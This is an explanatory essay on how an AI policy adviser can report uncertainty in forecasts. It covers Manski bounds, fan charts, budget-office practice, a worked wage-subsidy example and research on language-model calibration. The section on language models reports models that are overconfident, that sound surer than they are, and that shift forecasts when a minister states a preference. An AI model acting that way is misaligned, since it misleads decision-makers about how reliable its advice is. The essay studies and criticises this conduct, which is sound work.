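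Manski's remedy is to begin with assumptions that hardly anyone disputes, report the whole range of effects they allow, and then show how each stronger assumption narrows it. Suppose 40% of a group of jobseekers take a hiring voucher, and 55% of them have a job a year later. Of the 60% who don't take it, 45% have a job. We can't see how many takers would have found work without the voucher, or how many of the others would have found work with it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains how Manski gets bounds anyway, by setting each missing share to its lowest and highest possible value:

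- employment if everyone had a voucher: 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × (0% to 100%) = 22% to 82%
- employment if nobody did: 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × (0% to 100%) = 27% to 67%

The effect therefore lies between 22 − 67 = −45 points and 82 − 27 = +55 points, a range of 100 points. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states the general result that, without assumptions, the interval is always 100 points wide and always contains zero. If nobody has ever had a voucher and 49% of the group have jobs, the bounds are −49 and +51. Counting more people without vouchers would not narrow them.

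Assumptions do all of the narrowing.

| What the analyst assumes | Effect of the voucher, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −45 to +55 |
| A voucher never costs anyone a job | 0 to +55 |
| Also, takers would have done at least as well as the others, with or without vouchers | 0 to +10 |
| Takers and the others would have done equally well | +10 |

Each row is easier to use but harder to believe than the one above it. Even the second row could be wrong. In *Are Targeted Wage Subsidies Harmful?* (1985), Gary Burtless described an experiment in Dayton, Ohio, in which jobseekers with wage vouchers were less likely to find work than those without, perhaps because employers took the voucher as a sign of a weak applicant.

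Changing an assumption can reverse the answer. Manski and Daniel Nagin studied young offenders in Utah and asked whether residential confinement leads to more reoffending than treatment without confinement. Without assumptions about how judges choose sentences, they could conclude little. The data suggest that confining everyone would increase crime if judges choose whichever sentence minimises reoffending, but would reduce it if judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk.

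Bounds like these show a minister what an argument depends on, but they are a poor answer by themselves. A range from −45 to +55 includes effects that no economist would expect, and it doesn't indicate which values are likely. An adviser should therefore also give probabilities, which Manski's bounds don't rule out. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2018) suggests that CBO could publish the 10th and 90th percentiles of its forecasts, which form an 80% interval.

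### How official bodies report uncertainty

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as "fan charts" since 1996. Each chart shows a band of possible paths, shaded according to how likely each part is. Anyone can later check the bands against measured inflation. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the bands were relatively well calibrated for inflation and less so for economic growth.

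In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended dropping the charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, added little information and got little public attention. He preferred a central forecast with alternative scenarios, such as a path for inflation if energy prices jump. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations.

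The responses edited by Aikman and Barwell in *The Bernanke Review* include several objections to scenarios. David Aikman notes that outsiders could compare fan charts with outcomes over long periods, but it isn't clear how to do this with scenarios. Charles Goodhart thinks the choice of scenarios is even more arbitrary than the fan chart, because there are so many to choose from.

The Bank of England soon went further than Bernanke had proposed. When conflict in the Middle East made energy prices very uncertain, its April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, who sits on the committee that sets interest rates, writes in *Central reservations* (2026) that this had happened only once before in recent memory, early in the pandemic. He defends the fan chart and argues that scenarios can't supply a probability distribution.

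Scenarios are good for explaining how a policy could go wrong. But an AI adviser that offers a good case, a middling case and a bad case without probabilities can hardly ever turn out to be mistaken.

Scenarios help to explain forecast errors afterwards. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) reran the forecast with the energy prices that followed and attributed about half the error to them. An adviser that writes down its assumptions about the economy makes this kind of check possible.

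Budget offices, which have to forecast the effects of policies, use probabilities much less. CBO can compare a projected budget total with what the government later spends, so it used the errors in 23 earlier projections to draw a 90% range around its projections. But it gives a single figure for the effect of a bill. CBO (2025) explains that this figure is meant to be in the middle of the likely outcomes, and that it is the difference between two uncertain things, the budget under current law and the budget under the bill. It lists six sources of uncertainty, including how people will respond and what a vaguely worded bill requires. For example, CBO estimated that a bill on medical care for Native American prisoners would have no significant cost, but its estimate would have been higher if it had read the bill as the Indian Health Service did.

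CBO's reasons are partly practical. It told Congress that the budget process relies on specific dollar amounts (CBO, 2018). Its director had earlier acknowledged limits both on measuring the uncertainty and on helping legislators use the measurements (Elmendorf, 2014, *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates*).

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) rates how uncertain each policy's cost is because of the data, people's behaviour and the modelling, and highlights policies with a "high" or "very high" overall rating. The ratings show a minister where the doubt comes from, but the OBR's *Policy costings* page calls them subjective, and a minister can't tell from a "high" rating whether a policy forecast to cost £1 billion might cost £2 billion. British government departments, by contrast, must give low, central and high estimates when they propose legislation.

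So these bodies mostly give probabilities where they have a record of past errors, and otherwise describe the uncertainty in words or not at all. An AI adviser that has forecast the results of many experiments has such a record for part of its answer. It needs to combine that part with the rest while making clear which part the record supports.

### A worked answer

In an invented case, a government is considering a wage subsidy for a million unemployed people. Trials suggest that it would raise the share in work after a year by 2.0 percentage points. The adviser has forecast many similar trials, and after removing sampling error, its forecasts of the true effects have missed by a standard deviation (SD) of 1.0 point. If the national scheme were just another trial, the 80% interval would be

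2.0 ± 1.28 × 1.0, or 0.7 to 3.3 points.

But job centres would run the national scheme, voucher holders would compete with one another, and firms would expect the subsidy to last. The adviser judges that these differences could shift the effect by an SD of 1.5 points in either direction. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

2.0 ± 1.28 × √(1.0² + 1.5²), or −0.3 to 4.3 points.

If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the subsidy lowers employment rises from about 2% to 13%. Nearly 70% of the variance now comes from a number that nobody has checked, so the adviser should show how much the forecast depends on it.

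| SD of the unchecked error | 80% interval | Chance that the effect is below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 2% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 to 3.8 | 8% |
| 1.5 | −0.3 to 4.3 | 13% |
| 2.5 | −1.5 to 5.5 | 23% |

The adviser should also explain where the 1.5 came from, for example from how much results changed when governments took over other programmes. If most of the differences would push the result in the same direction, widening the interval isn't enough. For example, an adviser that expects competition between voucher holders to dominate should also lower the 2.0.

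The minister will also want to know whether more research would help. Another small trial would reduce only the checked error. Even if such trials removed it completely, the interval would still run from 0.1 to 3.9. A pilot in which job centres offered the subsidy throughout randomly chosen towns would test most of what the adviser is guessing. If the pilot measured the national effect with a standard error of 1.0, the combined SD would fall from 1.80 to

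√(1 / (1/1.80² + 1/1.0²)) ≈ 0.87,

and the interval would shrink from 4.6 points wide to 2.2.

An overconfident adviser would leave out nearly all of this:

> The wage subsidy will raise employment by 2.0 percentage points, creating 20,000 jobs. The evidence from trials is strong, and I recommend going ahead.

An evasive one would write something that is true of almost any policy:

> The effect of wage subsidies depends on programme design and economic conditions, among other things. Some studies have found benefits, while others raise concerns. Consulting a range of experts before deciding would be wise.

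A better answer is longer than either, but still fits on half a page:

> My best estimate is that the subsidy would raise employment by 2.0 percentage points after a year, or about 20,000 jobs, compared with not having it. There is an 80% chance that the true effect is between −0.3 and 4.3 points, and about a 13% chance that the subsidy would reduce employment. If the national scheme worked just as the trials did, the range would be 0.7 to 3.3, based on the errors in my past forecasts of similar trials. I widened it to allow for what changes when a scheme goes national, but how much to widen it is my judgement, which no results have tested. The subsidy could reduce employment if employers treat it as a sign that an applicant is hard to employ, which I have assumed would be rare. Without the subsidy, I expect 45% of the group to be in work in a year, though it could easily be 41% or 49%, so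 next year's employment rate alone won't show whether the subsidy worked. A pilot across randomly chosen towns could roughly halve my range, but another small trial would barely narrow it.

The last paragraph keeps the baseline apart from the effect, so that nobody mistakes a recession for a failure of the subsidy.

### When the adviser picks the best of many proposals

The 2.0 points would need a further correction if the adviser had forecast twenty schemes and recommended the subsidy because its forecast was the highest. A forecast can be high because the scheme is good or because the error happens to be favourable, and the highest forecast is usually high for both reasons. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

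Suppose the schemes' true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 point and an SD of 1.0. Each forecast equals the true effect plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.8, so each forecast is right on average. The scheme that looks best then turns out as follows.

| Number of schemes compared | Average forecast for the best-looking one | Its average true effect |
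|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 2.2 |

Comparing more schemes finds better ones, but the exaggeration in the top-ranked scheme's forecast grows faster than the improvement. Across all twenty schemes, 80% intervals of ±2.3 points contain the true effect 80% of the time, but for the top-ranked scheme they contain it only about 30% of the time. A minister who acts only on top recommendations would therefore find the adviser badly overconfident, even though its forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall.

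Shrinking each forecast towards the mean fixes this. The share of the distance to keep is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the forecasts, which is 1.0² / (1.0² + 1.8²) ≈ 0.24. The top forecast of 4.8 becomes

1.0 + 0.24 × (4.8 − 1.0) ≈ 1.9,

which matches the true average in the table. If some forecasts are less reliable than others, shrinking can also change the ranking. A forecast of 5 with an error SD of 3 shrinks to 1.4, while a forecast of 3 with an error SD of 1 shrinks only to 2.0 and moves ahead.

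If an adviser's forecasts already account for how well such schemes usually work, the adviser has done this shrinking and shouldn't repeat it. The wage-subsidy answer is safe only if the 2.0 forecast already accounts for this. The minister should ask whether it does. The minister should also ask how many schemes the adviser considered, because an AI model can draft and rank a hundred in an afternoon.

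### How language models express confidence

Several chatbots from a few years ago were usually overconfident when Miao Xiong and colleagues asked them to state a confidence with each answer (*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, 2024). Newer models do better on at least one relevant task. For five of the six that Vivalt tested, the models' intervals contained close to 80% of the experimental results.

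One cause of overconfidence is the way developers grade models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model should guess even when it is only 10% sure. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, the expected score from answering with confidence c would be c − 3(1 − c), so the model should answer only when c is above 75%.

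Developers can also train models directly for calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for right answers and used a Brier score to penalise mismatches between its stated confidence and its correctness. Its calibration improved and its accuracy didn't fall. This training requires questions with known answers, so any benefit to forecasts about untried policies has to carry over from other questions.

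A model can also sound more or less certain than it is. *MetaFaith* (2025), by Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and colleagues, compared how decisive models sounded with how uncertain they were, and found that most models matched the two poorly by default. A user can roughly check for this by asking separately for an interval. If an adviser writes that a subsidy "will boost employment" but its 80% interval for the effect includes zero, the wording is too strong.

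A user's wording can also change the forecast. In Yanjie He's tests, adding a made-up expert consensus to the prompt sharply reduced accuracy. Telling models that they were experienced econometricians didn't help, and 65% of their errors under that prompt were predictions of no significant change, which He interprets as too much hedging. These results come mostly from models that newer ones have surpassed, but a new model is easy to check. When Vivalt sent GPT-6 Astra identical requests twice, its forecasts changed by about 0.011 SD on average, or roughly half a percentage point for an employment rate near 50%. So if the forecast for a wage subsidy goes from 2.0 to 4.0 once the minister mentions being in favour of it, the wording is probably responsible.

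Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also counts giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty, which would rule out the evasive answer above. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. They also told models to express uncertainty in ordinary language by default and to give percentages when a user asked for them.

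That default suits everyday conversation better than policy advice, so a minister should ask for numbers. The ranking also depends on somebody eventually being able to tell which answers were right. Nobody can do that for a rejected policy, so the adviser isn't penalized for false confidence unless its developer tests it on other questions.

### How people react to a range

In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that admitting uncertainty about a number only slightly reduced people's trust in the number and its source. Officials often worry about losing the public's trust this way. Participants, including readers of the BBC News website in one experiment, read facts on topics such as unemployment and migration. They saw either a number alone, a number with a range, or a number with a sentence saying that it could be higher or lower. People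 noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words.

This favours giving a numerical range, such as "−0.3 to 4.3", over saying "there is some uncertainty". But the experiments were about existing facts, not forecasts of what a policy would do, and the participants weren't choosing anything. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes the wider evidence as mixed. Some studies found that stating uncertainty lowers confidence, and others found that it raises it.

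Lower trust can sometimes be good. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers even though the answers were no more accurate. A long list of caveats could therefore make a forecast seem more reliable than it is.

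A forecast's range can also fail to reach the public. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews with people involved in Britain's debate on minimum alcohol prices, many of whom thought that the models' uncertainties had not been conveyed. One academic didn't expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted some acknowledgement that the figure came from a model. An adviser can help by writing one sentence that a minister could repeat accurately, such as "it would probably create jobs, but there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that it would cost some".

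### When the minister wants one number

Manski repeats a story, which may not be true, that an economist once gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Many consultants agree that clients need a single figure. Manski considers three reasons for this view. The first is that people can't cope with uncertainty, but research finds that they differ a lot in how well they cope, and most can give sensible probabilities when asked. The second is that a single number saves effort, which is true, though it can also lead to worse decisions. The third is that a shared figure helps a group to coordinate, as when every member of Congress uses the same CBO estimate.

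The third reason is the strongest, but it doesn't require anyone to hide the range. CBO could keep its official figure for the budget rules and print a low and a high estimate beside it. This could backfire, because each party may quote the end of the range it prefers. Manski accepts that better information doesn't always improve the decisions of a divided legislature. But even without a range, critics can offer their own single numbers, as Holtz-Eakin did with the $562 billion.

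In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that there is no serious basis for thinking simpler theories are more likely to be true, and that nobody has shown that choosing by simplicity leads to better decisions. Both points count against a scientist who defends the single number as the prediction of the simplest theory that fits the data.

An adviser can often give the minister one number, as long as it answers the right question. Suppose the wage subsidy is worth its cost if it raises employment by at least 1.0 point. With an estimate of 2.0 and an SD of 1.8, the chance of that is 71%. Ignoring the unchecked error would raise it to 84%. A minister who wants only a yes or no can set a threshold in advance, such as going ahead if the chance is above two in three. Similarly, the European Food Safety Authority's experts suggest that officials who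 insist on hearing whether a product is "safe" should define how much certainty the word requires, so that scientists can answer without qualification.

If the minister doesn't trust a probability that depends so much on the adviser's judgement, they can plan for both ends of the range. If the true effect is −0.3, adopting the subsidy everywhere does 1.3 points worse than rejecting it, once the cost is included. If the effect is 4.3, rejecting it gives up 3.3 points. Offering it in a share d of the country's towns makes the two possible losses 1.3 × d and 3.3 × (1 − d). They are equal when d is about 0.72, and then neither can exceed about 0.9 points. Manski recommends this kind of diversification when a government doesn't know which policy is better. If the government chooses the towns by lottery, it can also compare them with the other 28% to find out how far off the forecast of 2.0 was.
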